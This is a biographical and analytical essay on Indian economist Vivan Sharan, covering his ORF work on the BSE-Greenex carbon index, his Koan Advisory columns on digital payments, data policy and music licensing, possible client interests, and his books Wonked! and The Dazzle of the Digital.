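# Vivan Sharan: career and writing on Indian digital and AI policy

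## Education, financial markets and the Observer Research Foundation, to 2015

Vivan Sharan is an Indian economist and technology policy adviser, and a partner at Koan Advisory Group, a New Delhi consultancy that works for companies, international organisations and governments. He writes columns for the Hindustan Times, Mint and other Indian newspapers, and has published books on India's economic ideology (2019) and its digital economy (2022). Before technology became his main subject, he worked in financial markets and then at a think tank, mostly on international economics and energy.

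Sharan has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from St. Stephen's College, University of Delhi, and a master's in economics from the University of Edinburgh, according to *Vivan Sharan*, a profile on the website of inSIG, an Indian school of internet governance. His first job was as a trader in international financial markets, according to his profile at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), the think tank he joined afterwards. Neither profile gives a date, an employer or a market, so it is hard to know what he traded or for how long. The earliest event in his career with a firm date is the February 2012 launch of a stock index he worked on while at ORF.

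### ORF and its donors

ORF is a large public policy think tank in New Delhi, founded in 1990. According to a participant's account for the Australian Political Exchange Council (2020), ORF's head, Sunjoy Joshi, described that period to visitors as a time of economic and security worries for India, and businesses, politicians and academics soon supported the think tank. The World Economic Forum's *Observer Research Foundation (ORF)* lists aims ranging from proposing policy alternatives to giving "direction to Indian foreign policy".

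Much of ORF's role in Indian policy debate comes from bringing people together. Its president, Samir Saran, curates the Raisina Dialogue, which Stanford HAI's *Samir Saran* describes as India's flagship annual platform on geopolitics. He also founded CyFy, a yearly conference on cybersecurity and internet governance. Officials, executives and foreign guests meet at such events, and ORF researchers get access to them that a university economist might wait years for.

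ORF publishes its donors. ORF's *Domestic contributions received* lists donations totalling about ₹37 crore (a crore is ten million) for the year to March 2025. Reliance Industries, the energy, retail and telecoms conglomerate, gave ₹22.5 crore of that, or 61%. ORF's *Foreign contributions received* shows roughly another ₹18.5 crore for the same period, with the Gates Foundation as the largest single donor. Reliance gave about 41% of the combined total.

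The type of funding probably matters more than the percentage. ORF records the Reliance payments as core funding and general grants, which help to keep the institution running. It records every other domestic payment that year as project funding, including ₹8.5 crore from Aramco's Indian arm and smaller sums from Facebook, Lockheed Martin and India's Ministry of External Affairs.

These donor lists start in April 2016, slightly after the period covered here. In the first twelve months, Reliance gave about ₹21.3 crore of the ₹27.7 crore from domestic donors, or 77%, and it seems a fair guess that ORF relied on the company at least as heavily before then. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter are also listed as project donors that year. This funding is relevant because ORF publishes on energy and technology policy and several of its donors have large interests in both, but it doesn't show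 that a donor shaped anything Sharan wrote.

### Sharan's posts

Sharan's most senior post at ORF was chief executive of its Global Governance Initiative. The job description is vague (he "engaged governments on diverse public policy areas"), but one programme he ran was the Asian Forum on Global Governance, a ten-day policy school that ORF organises each year with the ZEIT-Stiftung, a foundation in Hamburg. According to Observer Research Foundation's *Asian Forum on Global Governance*, the school usually takes 50 to 60 young leaders. Heads of government, ministries, chief executives and non-profit organisations nominate candidates, and a jury of Indian and German experts selects the participants. 5 Dariya News' *Vice President Interacts with Participants of 4TH Asian Forum on Global Governance* reported that the fourth Forum had 46 participants from 33 countries, all aged between 28 and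 35, and that they met India's Vice President. The Forum is also called the Raisina Young Fellows Programme, after ORF's big conference.

He also worked for ORF as a consultant. He took part in its initiative on BRICS (a grouping formed by Brazil, Russia, India and China, later joined by South Africa and then other countries) and helped steer its research on multilateral economic relations, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Vivan Sharan*. Later, when Koan Advisory took up most of his time, he stayed connected to ORF as a visiting fellow supporting its programmes on the "new economy".

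### The carbon index

Sharan's most concrete credited work from this period was on a stock index. ORF says he "aided the design and operation" of India's first carbon efficiency index, on the Bombay Stock Exchange (BSE), but does not name it. It is almost certainly the BSE-GREENEX, which the exchange launched on 22 February 2012. That day, domain-b's *BSE launches 'Greenex' for eco-friendly investors* (2012) described it in nearly the same words, as the country's first index based on carbon efficiency. ORF's link to the GREENEX also supports this identification. BSE built the index with a company called gTrade, which had the support of ORF, the German development agency GIZ and the Indian Institute of Management (IIM) in Ahmedabad. The exchange's release, carried in Mondo Visione's *Launch Of BSE-GREENEX To Promote Investments In Green India* (2012), identifies Samir Saran as gTrade's chairman.

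A stock index tracks the combined value of a chosen list of shares. Emissions helped determine which companies were included in Greenex, a carbon index, but each company's weight then depended on its market value, so cleaner companies did not count for more because of their lower emissions.

Selection started from the BSE 100, a list of large Indian companies. Amit Garg, who coordinated the project at IIM Ahmedabad, explained in Rediff's *BSE to launch green index* (2012) that the evaluation used annual reports and other public information to cover greenhouse emissions over four financial years, from 2007-08 to 2010-11. One of the main measures was emissions intensity, which Governance Now's *All new green index at Bombay Stock Exchange* (2012) defines as total emissions divided by total revenue. MoneyWorks4Me's *BSE to unveil second thematic index- BSE-GREENEX- on February 22* (2012) states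 that the designers compared each company only with the best in its own industry. Without that rule, banks and software firms would fill the list because they burn so little fuel. The designers then used a proprietary formula to combine the carbon figures with market value and turnover, and took the top twenty companies.

Business Standard's *Banks, cap goods firms dominate BSE Greenex* reported that the index weighted companies by free-float market value, the value of the shares that ordinary investors can trade. The exchange capped each company's weight at 6% at each rebalancing.

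Suppose cement maker A emits 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide on revenue of ₹10,000 crore, and cement maker B emits 6 million tonnes on ₹6,000 crore.

- Intensity of A: 8,000,000 / 10,000 = 800 tonnes per crore of revenue
- Intensity of B: 6,000,000 / 6,000 = 1,000 tonnes per crore of revenue

A ranks higher than B, although it emits more in total. If only A enters the index, and its free float is worth ₹30,000 crore out of ₹1,500,000 crore for all twenty members, its weight is 2%. A bank with a free float of ₹120,000 crore would have a weight of 8%, but the cap lowers this to 6%, and the other members' weights rise to make up the difference. If A then halves its emissions, its intensity falls to 400, but its weight does not change.

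The index therefore rewarded a company for meeting the standard and gave no extra reward for doing better. The reward could also be slow, because the exchange reviewed the list twice a year but added new emissions figures only in September.

Dividing by revenue causes another problem. If B raises its prices by 30% and sells the same amount of cement, its revenue rises to ₹7,800 crore and its intensity falls to about 770, which beats A, even though B has not saved a single tonne. According to Governance Now's report, the index "assumed" intensity to be a close proxy for energy efficiency, which is quite a big assumption for companies whose prices vary a lot.

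The first list looked odd for a green index, though comparing companies within their industries explains much of this. It included Tata Steel, Ambuja Cements and the power generator NTPC, according to Governance Now's *BSE launches first-ever live carbon index BSE-Greenex* (2012). NDTV's *Five facts about the BSE's GREENEX* puts Tata Steel's weight at launch at 6.7%, the largest in the index and above the cap that applied at rebalancing. Infosys, Wipro, Coal India and Reliance Industries were left out. Reliance's absence is at least mildly reassuring about the index's independence, because much of ORF's money came from Reliance in the years for which there are funding lists.

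BSE soon had a second index, Carbonex, which dates from 30 November 2012. Unlike Greenex, Carbonex adjusted each company's weight according to its relative carbon performance (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *Sustainable Investment Space in India*, 2017).

The people behind Greenex thought green companies made better investments, and Garg said the index had beaten the Sensex, BSE's main index of thirty large companies, in dry runs. *Green is Good in Indian Stock Market* (Tripathi and Bhandari, 2012) compared the monthly returns of the twenty Greenex companies with those of other portfolios from April 2000 to March 2012. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the green portfolio gained an average of 0.14% a month, while the market lost 0.59%. Before the crisis, it had done slightly worse than the non-green shares, but the difference was not statistically significant.

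This is weaker support than it looks, because the exchange picked the twenty companies in 2012, partly for their size, and companies that were large in 2012 had usually done well over the previous decade. An investor in 2007 could not have used the list, which did not exist yet. Fifteen of the twenty were also in the Sensex, so the results may reflect the resilience of big, established firms as much as anything to do with carbon. The same objection applies to the dry runs, to the extent that they applied a list chosen later to earlier prices.

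Greenex later grew to 25 companies, as TERI's *Low Carbon Development in China and India* records, and by 2015 transport equipment makers and healthcare firms made up almost 44% of the index, while power companies made up about 2%. BSE's index subsidiary, Asia Index, stopped calculating both Greenex and Carbonex on 2 September 2024. Its notice, *Discontinuation of BSE CARBONEX & BSE GREENEX Indices* (2024), gives no reason.

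Sharan's share of the design is unclear. The exchange's release lists Saran, Garg and Joshi among the speakers at the launch but does not mention Sharan. Garg credited IIM Ahmedabad with the carbon assessment and BSE with the financial side, while MoneyWorks4Me credited gTrade with the carbon analytics. The claim that Sharan helped comes from ORF's profile of him. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but "aided" could mean anything from working on the formula to managing the project.

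The reasoning behind the index is clearer than Sharan's part in it. Its sponsors presented Greenex as a market-based mechanism in which investors would see which companies used energy well and invest in them, and companies would respond. The mechanism also relied on the state, because the emissions estimates depended on energy-use data that the government required companies to disclose. Sharan was working within this approach, though it would be a stretch to treat it as his own position.

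### The commentaries

ORF's page for Sharan lists 22 commentaries, some from after 2015. One group deals with the world economy after the financial crisis: Greece's debts, the rise of the yuan and Chinese inflation, and China's interest in Special Drawing Rights, the reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund issues. Another group follows from his BRICS work and includes pieces on India's motives over Iran and on what BRICS meant to Brazil.

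Energy is the subject closest to the Greenex index. *The Market for Energy Efficiency in India - No PATS on the Back Yet* puns on Perform, Achieve and Trade (PAT), a government scheme that sets efficiency targets for large industrial energy users and lets those that beat their targets sell certificates to those that fall short. Greenex relied instead on investors to reward efficiency. Two other pieces, one of them in Hindi, cover coal and climate policy.

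The headlines on domestic policy are blunter than the others. They include *Fix the economy, don't target big business* and *Government of India should not Make in India*, a play on the manufacturing campaign that the government began in 2014. A piece on the 2015-16 budget has the subtitle *Hopes for a market driven rebalance*. These suggest that he wanted the state to do less and markets to do more, but newspaper editors often write the headlines, so they are weak evidence of his views and a better guide to the questions he took up. One title, *Breaking down hurdles to e-commerce*, concerns digital markets, which would soon occupy most of his working life.

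## Koan Advisory and the newspaper columns on digital markets, 2016 to 2019

By 2016 Sharan was writing mainly about digital markets, as a partner at Koan Advisory Group, which advises companies in those markets. He advises Fortune 500 companies, among others, according to his profile at the International Institute of Communications. ZoomInfo's *Koan Advisory Group*, a data broker's summary and so a fairly weak source, lists "research-based advocacy" and coalition building among the firm's services. This seems to mean researching policy questions and helping clients make their case to officials.

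It is unclear exactly when Koan began or who founded it with Sharan. It was active by March 2015, when its blog reposted Saran and Sharan's *Behind the lines of credit* (2015), a column on Indian loans to other developing countries. The blog called Sharan a "Koan Partner", and Mint called him a "founding partner" in October 2016.

The firm's early work was varied. Koan Advisory (2016) reported that it had organised the opening of a Nepalese public diplomacy programme, supported a UN inquiry into sustainable finance and written a white paper on digital payments for a traders' alliance. The firm also files comments with the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), which regulates broadcasting prices as well as telecoms. For example, Koan Advisory Group (2023) responded to calls for online services to pay network charges, and Koan Advisory Group (2026) commented on rules for television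 delivered through apps.

Koan has close personal links with the Esya Centre, a small New Delhi think tank. Esya's mission, according to Esya Centre's *Access*, is to produce empirical research and new policy ideas. Sharan was an adviser to Esya by November 2019, and his inSIG profile lists him as a board member. Meghna Bal, who later wrote a book with him, is Esya's director and an adviser to Koan, according to ThePrint's *Posts by Meghna Bal*. These links don't show that Koan owns or funds Esya.

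From 2016 to 2019, Sharan's columns ran mostly in Mint, a business daily, and also in The Wire, The Pioneer and Financial Express. Some had little to do with technology. In Financial Express he criticised India's large dairy cooperatives for resisting free trade, and in *India should now get its trade negotiation act together* (Sharan, 2019) he warned that leaving talks on a large Asian trade pact had cost India goodwill. Four of his arguments about digital markets are detailed enough to test.

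### The state as regulator and competitor

*Government of India should not Make in India* (Sharan and Saran, 2016) argued that "governments should not be both regulators and competitors", a narrower claim than its headline suggests. Sharan wrote the piece for Mint with Samir Saran, then vice-president of ORF, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. A government that owns a company in a market has a reason to write rules that favour that company, or to put off reform in the hope that the company will do the job instead. Private investors may then stay away.

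They drew their evidence from three industries. In telecoms, they blamed slow reform partly on the state operator BSNL, because policymakers hoped its network would spare them harder changes, such as easing the permissions companies need to lay cables. In broadcasting, they complained that the public broadcaster, Prasar Bharati, held on to spectrum and benefited from a law that made private channels share major sports broadcasts. In payments, they objected to RuPay, a card network that competes with Visa and MasterCard.

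RuPay is the weakest example. It belongs to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), the bank-owned body that runs the country's main retail payment systems. Sharan and Saran treated RuPay as a state venture because the Reserve Bank "heavily guided" NPCI, but a year later Sharan called NPCI a "non-government body". The BSNL example shows a state company performing badly, but does not quite show that its existence held up reform.

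Sharan's arguments are best supported in broadcasting, where his later evidence was stronger. Sharan (2018), in *Reinterpreting public interest broadcasting*, attacked a plan by the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting to change the sports law. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2017 that private channels had to share their signals with Prasar Bharati only for use on its own networks. The ministry wanted private cable and satellite networks to carry the same matches on Prasar Bharati's channels too. Advertisers would then pay the original broadcaster less, and Prasar Bharati would collect advertising money without having bought the rights. The ministry had a clear conflict of interest because it licenses the private broadcasters, was drafting the rule and gives Prasar Bharati large grants.

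Still, a conflict of interest is a reason to separate the regulator from the owner, which does not require the state to leave the market. A public company may also serve places that private firms find unprofitable. Sharan and Saran partly concede this by limiting their advice to markets where "neither capital nor technology are constraints". Their advice therefore works better for payment cards and sports channels than for rural broadband, where capital is a constraint. In The Wire in May 2016, Sharan himself had asked the government to provide secure digital infrastructure for everyone.

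Sharan proposed "co-regulation" as the state's approach in a July 2016 article in The Wire about Uber's conflict with traditional taxis. He argued that both sides wanted some form of monopoly and that governments should police it in both. But he thought governments should start by lowering barriers to entry. Karnataka had done the opposite by requiring ride-hailing licensees to have at least 100 taxis. Under his proposal, technology companies would be open about how their services work, governments would manage the transition, and consumers' experience would count as evidence of a service's quality.

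Sharan never explained who would write the rules under co-regulation or punish a company that broke them. If companies supply most of the information and also help draft the rules, co-regulation could easily become self-regulation with government approval. A later Mint column, from February 2019, gives some idea of what he had in mind. In it, Sharan and his colleague Trishi Jindal praised nine online video companies for adopting a code to keep adult content away from children, and presented "transparent self-regulation" as the alternative to censorship.

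### The 25 billion payments target

The government's budget for 2017-18 set a target of 25 billion digital transactions in the year. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) expected to contribute about 11 billion of these, or 44%, and the other 14 billion would have to come from the Reserve Bank's systems and private card networks. Almost halfway through the year, Sharan concluded in Mint's *Assessing the 25 billion digital payments target* (2017) that NPCI's part of the plan was unachievable.

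He examined three of NPCI's products, starting with IMPS, an instant bank transfer service. IMPS had handled just over 500 million transactions the year before and needed to reach one billion. Mint printed the first-quarter rate for IMPS as 6.5 million transactions a month, almost certainly a misprint for 65 million, because the printed rate would give 78 million a year, a fall of about 85%.

NPCI projected 3.3 billion transactions for AEPS, which lets people use their bank accounts with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. But more than 95% of the previous year's AEPS transactions were identity checks in which no money moved. RuPay was supposed to reach about three billion transactions, and Sharan thought, based on the first quarter, that it would reach less than 25% of that.

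His figures allow a rough forecast for the whole country:

- IMPS: 65 million × 12 = 0.78 billion, against a target of 1 billion
- AEPS: 5% of 3.3 billion = 0.17 billion actual payments, against 3.3 billion
- RuPay: at most 0.75 billion, against 3 billion

Together these come to 1.7 billion instead of 7.3 billion, a shortfall of 5.6 billion. If every other system hit its target, India would end the year at about 19.4 billion. Counting all the projected AEPS identity checks as payments raises the total to 22.5 billion, which is still too low.

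The government eventually counted about 20.7 billion payments in 2017-18, or 83% of the 25 billion target, so Sharan was right about the overall result. The country passed 25 billion a year late, with about 31 billion payments in 2018-19. But he was wrong about IMPS. Reserve Bank figures show just over one billion IMPS payments in 2017-18, so NPCI narrowly met a target he had said it would miss. He had assumed that the first quarter's rate would continue, which tends to underestimate a service that is growing quickly.

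Sharan particularly disliked the subsidy. The government had set aside ₹4.5 billion for cashback and referral bonuses to promote BHIM, NPCI's payment app, and he asked why taxpayers were investing in a bank-owned company's products. But a payment system becomes more useful as more people join, so an ambitious target and some early subsidy may be worth it even if the country falls short.

Sharan also had a broader criticism of NPCI, which ran the payment network, sold its own products on it and set the rules for everyone else. He thought it was starting to resemble "a combination of a regulator and a natural monopoly". He relied on the report of a finance ministry committee under Ratan Watal, and wanted the government to follow the report's advice by broadening NPCI's ownership and letting new companies run payment infrastructure. The Centre for Internet and Society dates the report to December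 2016.

The column never names the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), NPCI's system for instant payments between bank accounts by phone, which in hindsight is its big omission. It describes the BHIM app as part of AEPS, although BHIM runs on UPI. UPI handled about 0.9 billion payments in 2017-18. In August 2025 alone it handled more than 20 billion, not far short of the full-year target that India had missed.

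That growth counts heavily against one of his claims, that NPCI had shut non-bank companies out of its network. Amol Kulkarni, writing for the consumer policy group CUTS, reported that UPI recorded 145.64 million transactions in December 2017, three months after the column, and that non-bank providers such as Google Tez and PhonePe accounted for about 94% of them. Sharan had a point about unequal membership, since non-banks still had to work through a partner bank, but the arrangement plainly didn't stop them from reaching customers.

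UPI's growth is much weaker evidence against his worry about monopoly. A single network can be popular and still have too much power, and UPI's success has left India more dependent on NPCI than it was in 2017. His firm is still engaged with the question. A later column in ThePrint's series with Koan called free UPI "a revolution" but complained of rising costs and slipping quality, and urged the Reserve Bank to try again to create a competitor.

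### Data and the draft e-commerce policy

In early 2019 the government published a second draft of a national e-commerce policy, which treated the data that Indians generate as a national resource with the state as its trustee. Bal and Sharan replied in March with *Uncertain steps towards an E-commerce policy*. They thought the draft misunderstood what causes innovation. They accepted that data is valuable, but said raw data is not much use until someone organises and applies it, which companies do because they expect to profit. Companies would have less reason to do this work, they argued, if the state could make them hand over the result.

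They compared data with other intellectual property and pointed out that Indian copyright law counts databases as literary works. They also gave the example of a start-up forced to share its datasets and source code with a larger domestic rival, a requirement that could discourage small companies from entering data businesses.

Bal and Sharan's second argument was that the government should release its own non-sensitive data before claiming a right to anyone else's. The state holds more data about individuals and communities than anyone else, and in 2012 it launched a portal to publish its datasets. Bal and Sharan complained that most of them were missing, incomplete or outdated.

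This second argument is better, at least as a matter of priorities. Opening government data takes nothing from a private company and would help small firms straight away, and a government could do it while also having private companies share their data. But there is no explanation of how the portal was assessed, and a badly run portal is weak evidence on whether private companies should share data too.

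The incentive argument has a bigger gap. A film studio needs copyright because films are expensive to make and cheap to copy. But a shopping site records what customers buy in the course of business, and would probably collect much of that data even if it had to share some of it. Copyright in a database also generally protects the selection and arrangement of the contents, not the underlying facts. And a sharing rule could apply only to dominant companies, which would address the example of the small firm and its larger rival.

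Sharan had recognised dominance as a problem in Mint in September 2018, explaining that internet companies tend towards monopoly because each new user makes a service more attractive to the next, and calling for stronger competition regulation. Access to data may well be part of the same problem, since a company with more users has more data to learn from. The disagreement is over whether competition law can deal with the problem after the fact or whether smaller companies need access to the data first. Bal and Sharan did not address that question in their reply.

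His wider evidence for the importance of intellectual property was also rather loose. In a January 2019 column against what he called "digital socialism", he cited research finding that fewer than 10% of American manufacturers had filed for intellectual property but that these firms accounted for 90% of goods exports. This is consistent with his view that innovation makes firms competitive, but it could also be because large exporters can afford more patent lawyers.

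The 2019 column is also in some tension with Sharan's earlier writing. In The Wire in May 2016, he called big companies' reluctance to share data "an untenable 20th century legacy". He was talking about transparency over transactions and taxes, and it is consistent to want companies to share data with the authorities but not with competitors. But the 2019 column would have been stronger if it had made that distinction.

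Bal and Sharan also faulted the draft for neglecting exports. The draft proposed customs duties on digital products from abroad, and they expected trading partners to impose duties in return. They cited China's immediate retaliation against American tariffs on $16 billion of goods in 2018. The risk is real, but a trade dispute between the two largest economies is an imperfect guide to how other countries would treat India.

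### Statutory licensing and music streaming

In April 2019, Sharan wrote a column in Mint, *The country's copyright law requires a digital reboot*, about a dispute between Spotify and Warner over statutory licensing. Statutory licensing lets a user take copyrighted work at an officially set price without the owner's agreement, and Section 31D of India's Copyright Act gives broadcasters this right. Spotify invoked the section when it entered India in early 2019, to use music that Warner controlled, and Warner went to the Bombay High Court to stop it.

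He argued that the usual reasons for regulating broadcasters do not apply to streaming. Unlike radio and television stations, streaming services don't use scarce public spectrum. Listeners can switch between services very easily, since they need no new equipment. Net neutrality rules also stop telecom companies from favouring some online services over others, so small services get the same network access as large ones. He therefore saw no market failure that would justify overriding the owner, and wanted Parliament, not judges, to settle the matter. He also criticised a 2016 government memorandum that seemed to stretch section 31D to cover the internet.

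He returned to the subject in The Pioneer in November 2019 with Megha Patnaik, an economist and Esya fellow. They argued that the section had already achieved its purpose of getting music to the public. All India Radio reached more than 99% of the population, there were also 369 private stations, and over 90% of music consumption was digital. They now saw variety as the problem. If two streaming services want a small label's catalogue of Bhojpuri songs, voluntary licensing lets the label sell one of them exclusive rights or have them bid against each other. Under a statutory licence, both services can take the songs at the official rate, so the label loses its bargaining power.

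But record labels can have strong bargaining power even when listeners can switch easily. A streaming service needs most of the popular catalogue and can't replace a missing hit with another song, so a big label can demand a very high price or keep a new service out of the market. Exclusive deals might help the small Bhojpuri label, but they could also leave listeners paying for several subscriptions. In 2018 the United States created a blanket statutory licence that lets streaming services use musical compositions, so statutory licensing isn't necessarily a relic of radio.

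The Bombay High Court ruled on the question in the same month as the Mint column, in a case between the label Tips and the streaming service Wynk. It held that section 31D covered only radio and television broadcasting, and that the government's memorandum could not extend it. Spotify and Warner ended their dispute with a licensing deal in January 2020. A larger bench of the court upheld the Tips ruling in October 2022.

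The court gave Sharan the result he wanted, although he had wanted to keep it out of the matter. The judges were interpreting existing law, so their ruling does not settle whether Parliament should change it. That depends on who has more bargaining power, and Sharan offered little evidence about that.

### Client interests

Sharan had a professional stake in these subjects and was fairly open about its general nature. Newspapers usually identified him as a partner at Koan, and several columns carried a note that the views were personal. CreativeFirst, the film studios' website, gave more detail in his byline on a July 2018 post he co-wrote, stating that he "steers advocacy efforts" at Koan and sat on an industry committee for media and entertainment. The post opposed a Tamil Nadu tax that treated films differently according to their language. In March 2019 he wrote another post for the site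 on behalf of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large American studios. It reported approvingly on the association's call for simpler rules on building cinemas.

His columns often favoured the owners of films, songs and broadcasts. He opposed price controls on television channels, compulsory sharing of sports signals and statutory licences for streaming. We can't tell from the columns whether these positions reflected the interests of clients, a consistent belief in property rights and market prices, or a belief of that kind that led him to clients who shared it.

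Sharan also opposed big technology companies at times. He was against Spotify in the argument over section 31D, and he and Patnaik warned that "global music streaming giants" would get Indian catalogues "for a pittance". In 2018 he criticised cheap smartphone brands for making money from their users' privacy. In the 2019 column with Jindal, he complained that global companies such as Twitter gave their Indian executives too little authority to deal with the government. His proposed remedy was more engagement between companies and officials, which is the sort of work Koan does.

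SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, describes in *Big Tech Lobbying in India* how large technology companies financed consultancies and think tanks during the fight over a 2024 competition bill and could then cite the resulting work as support. SOMO does not name Koan, Esya or Sharan, so its findings are not evidence about them.

The most specific overlap concerns payments. Koan wrote its 2016 white paper for the Alliance for Digital Bharat, which an Indian traders' confederation had set up with support from MasterCard. Koan does not say who paid for the work. It released the paper in December, two months after a column by Sharan and Saran criticised RuPay, MasterCard's Indian rival, and nine months before a column by Sharan criticised RuPay's owner. There is no evidence that anyone paid for either column, and readers could check his payment figures. But Mint's readers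 learned only that he worked at Koan, and many would probably have liked to know about the alliance too.

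## Two books on economic policy and digital technology, 2019 to 2022

Sharan's first book, *Wonked!: India in Search of an Economic Ideology* (Bloomsbury, 2019), tried to explain what was wrong with Indian economic policymaking in general. According to the publisher's summary, India's economy changed radically after a crisis forced the country to liberalise (in 1991, when it had nearly run out of foreign currency), but its leaders still lack "conceptual clarity" about economic policy. As a result, parties with very different politics have ended up with much the same economic and foreign policies.

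Policies that conflict with each other suggest that nobody is working from a clear set of principles. Similar policies are not enough to show that a doctrine is missing, because governments would also have them if they agreed with each other, or if they disagreed but faced the same budget and voters. Some of Sharan's columns from 2019 contain evidence of conflicting policies.

His remedy is an economic ideology that would strengthen India's institutions and serve its citizens, based on principles "acceptable to multiple stakeholders". An ideology is most useful when interests conflict and someone has to lose, but principles that everyone accepts may be too general to decide who.

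Booksellers give different publication dates for Sharan's *Wonked!* (2019). A German listing dates the hardback to 10 January 2019, while a New Delhi bookseller gives 31 December, and the e-book is dated 26 December. December seems much more likely, because neither Sharan's byline on a 14 January column in Mint nor his bylines in the autumn mention a book. The column was about digital markets, one of the book's subjects, and a newspaper would normally mention a book published four days earlier.

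Endorsements for Sharan's *Wonked!* praise its "rare conceptual clarity". Acharya's four-page review, *Vivan Sharan, Wonked*, appeared in the Indian Journal of Labour Economics in 2020. According to the author's note, Sharan sat on the boards of several start-ups, including ones in online marketing and clinical research, and took part in social ventures in infrastructure and agriculture, so he had some personal stake in the book's subjects in addition to his clients' interests.

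### The argument on digital markets

Sharan applies his framework to one sector at a time, including digital regulation, farming, electricity and foreign policy. His thinking on digital markets is easiest to follow step by step because he set it out in the January column.

Sharan (2019), in *How to realize value from digital markets in 2019*, began with the puzzle of why Indian companies made little money from the country's digital markets, even though those markets had added tens of millions of people in 2018 and India's data consumption was among the highest in the world. China had about 15 times as many unicorns (start-ups worth at least a billion dollars) as India, although its economy was only 2.5 times as large after adjusting for prices. India's telecom companies earned some of the lowest revenues per user anywhere, and its market for paid services such as online video was far smaller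 than Singapore's.

He then argued that value comes mostly from new products that people will pay for, so he put intellectual property at the centre, balanced against consumers' access. This led him to reject "digital socialism", his name for the idea that the state should redistribute the value in private data. He compared compulsory data sharing to China's requirement that foreign manufacturers form joint ventures with local firms. He thought both weaken the incentive to innovate and make it harder for a company to protect what it has developed.

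Sharan then compared the United States and China. The United States had kept about 25% of world GDP for three decades and accounted for around a third of global exports of intellectual property. China's share of world GDP had risen from just under 4% in 1991 to 15%, partly, he thought, at the expense of emerging markets such as India. If India made companies open up their data, he expected Chinese firms to gain the most. They had plenty of cash, their brands already had two-thirds of the Indian smartphone market, and they were used to working under state control. He concluded that the government should support research and enforce intellectual property rights more strongly.

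China is a problem for this argument. Sharan used its unicorns to show what India was missing, but they grew under heavy state control, behind a firewall that kept out Google and Facebook, as he pointed out that November. China's share of world output rose from 4% to 15% while America's stayed at 25%, and a poor country might well prefer China's record.

Low revenue per user is also weak evidence of failure. Indians used so much data largely because a price war had made it cheap, and their savings were a real benefit even though they did not raise any company's valuation.

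His worry about Chinese companies was reasonable, but the government's most dramatic action against them, banning TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, followed a deadly border clash and had nothing to do with intellectual property.

### Farming, electricity and trade

*Wonked!* discusses how India can get more value from agriculture. Sharan had discussed a similar problem in his October 2019 column on dairy. India produces a fifth of the world's milk but exports hardly any. Sharan partly blamed the large cooperatives, which opposed trade deals to protect their home market. He added that most appointments at the milk unions behind Amul, the best-known cooperative, were political, and that milk prices were often held down before elections.

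He also estimated what a small producer earns in a day:

- Milk: 2.4 cows × 3 litres = 7.2 litres
- Sales at ₹44 a litre: about ₹317
- Left after spending 70% on feed: about ₹95

Sharan rounded this to ₹100 and called it optimistic, because he had assumed the farmer receives the full retail price. He had also used the world's average herd size instead of India's. The result is about ₹2,850 a month, more than five times the ₹516 average in the government's dairy plan.

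These figures show that small dairy farmers earn very little, but they don't show that cooperatives are the reason. A farmer whose cow gives three litres a day would not get more milk by switching to a private dairy. Imports from New Zealand could also lower the price of milk before exports grow enough to help. Sharan was counting on private dairies, which had expanded their processing faster than the cooperatives, to find buyers abroad for products like cheese. The cooperatives would be unlikely to accept that risk, which makes it hard to find principles that suit everyone.

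Sharan asks why India has electricity shortages when it has a power surplus. Both can happen at once because a surplus means that power stations could generate more than the country uses, but homes get only what their local distribution company buys and delivers. Many of these companies, most of them state-owned, have sold power below cost, so buying more can increase their losses. This fits his thesis fairly well, because governments invited private investors to build power stations but kept retail prices under political control.

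Phone manufacturing is an even better example of conflicting policies. The government wanted companies to make phones in India, so it taxed imported ones at 20%. In a May 2019 column, Sharan showed that imports of finished phones had fallen from ₹47,439 crore in 2014-15 to ₹9,592 crore in the first eleven months of 2018-19, but imports of parts had risen from ₹47,011 crore to about ₹1,02,000 crore (1.02 trillion rupees). The combined import bill rose by about 18%. Assembly accounts for only 5% or 6% of a smartphone's value, so India had mostly replaced imported phones with imported parts. The government then began taxing parts too, although it had committed to zero tariffs on such products at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

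The total doesn't prove that the policy failed, since Indians may have bought more phones or more expensive ones. Sharan wanted tax breaks and better infrastructure instead of tariffs. In 2020 the government started paying manufacturers bonuses tied to their output, and phone exports have since risen far above the 2012-13 peak of ₹14,487 crore he used for comparison. That is decent evidence for incentives, but the government also kept tariffs, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

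The foreign policy question in *Wonked!* is how India should act in a world where economics and politics are "coupled". Sharan gave a fairly specific answer, to keep negotiating, in his November 2019 column on the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), the Asian trade pact that India had just abandoned. He pointed out that the United States and China had both joined e-commerce talks among 76 countries at the WTO despite their trade war, while India had stayed out. India had also missed the early stages of the 1986 to 1993 negotiations on intellectual property, and found the main terms already in place when it joined. He expected the same to happen if India came back to RCEP later. These are good reasons to keep negotiating, but they don't show that India should have signed.

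### *The Dazzle of the Digital*

Sharan's second book questions whether digital technology brings progress, which his writing on digital markets had mostly assumed. In *The Dazzle of the Digital*, Bal and Sharan (2022) criticised what the publisher's summary calls an "impulsive conflation of the digital with the modern", meaning the popular belief that more data and information will turn "seamlessly" into knowledge and value. They argued that digital technology can hold progress back. Routledge published the 124-page book, subtitled *Unbundling India Online*, on 26 October 2022. Sharan's co-author, Meghna Bal, was then a fellow at the Esya Centre.

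An 18-page chapter, "A Brief History of the Politics of Technology in India", follows the introduction to Bal and Sharan's *Dazzle of the Digital* (2022). The next chapter, "Defaulting to e-Governance", is about the state. The word "Defaulting" suggests that officials turn to digital systems before they have worked out what is wrong with the old ones. A bookseller's subject list for the book includes land records, the rural employment guarantee, complaint systems and Jan Dhan Yojana, a government programme to give every household a bank account.

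Land records are one example of how the problem could arise. Suppose a village register still names a farmer's dead father as the owner of her field, and the government scans the register and puts it online without correcting the mistake. A clerk who knew the family might have resolved this in person, but a bank in the city checks the website, sees her father's name and refuses her a loan. The government has spent money on making the register faster to search, but she still needs someone to settle who owns the land.

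Still, paper offices have serious faults too. The same clerk might have wanted a bribe or changed the entry for a neighbour, and an online record makes both harder. So the case against e-governance is strongest where the government digitises a broken process without fixing it first, and much weaker where the main problem was long queues or a dishonest clerk.

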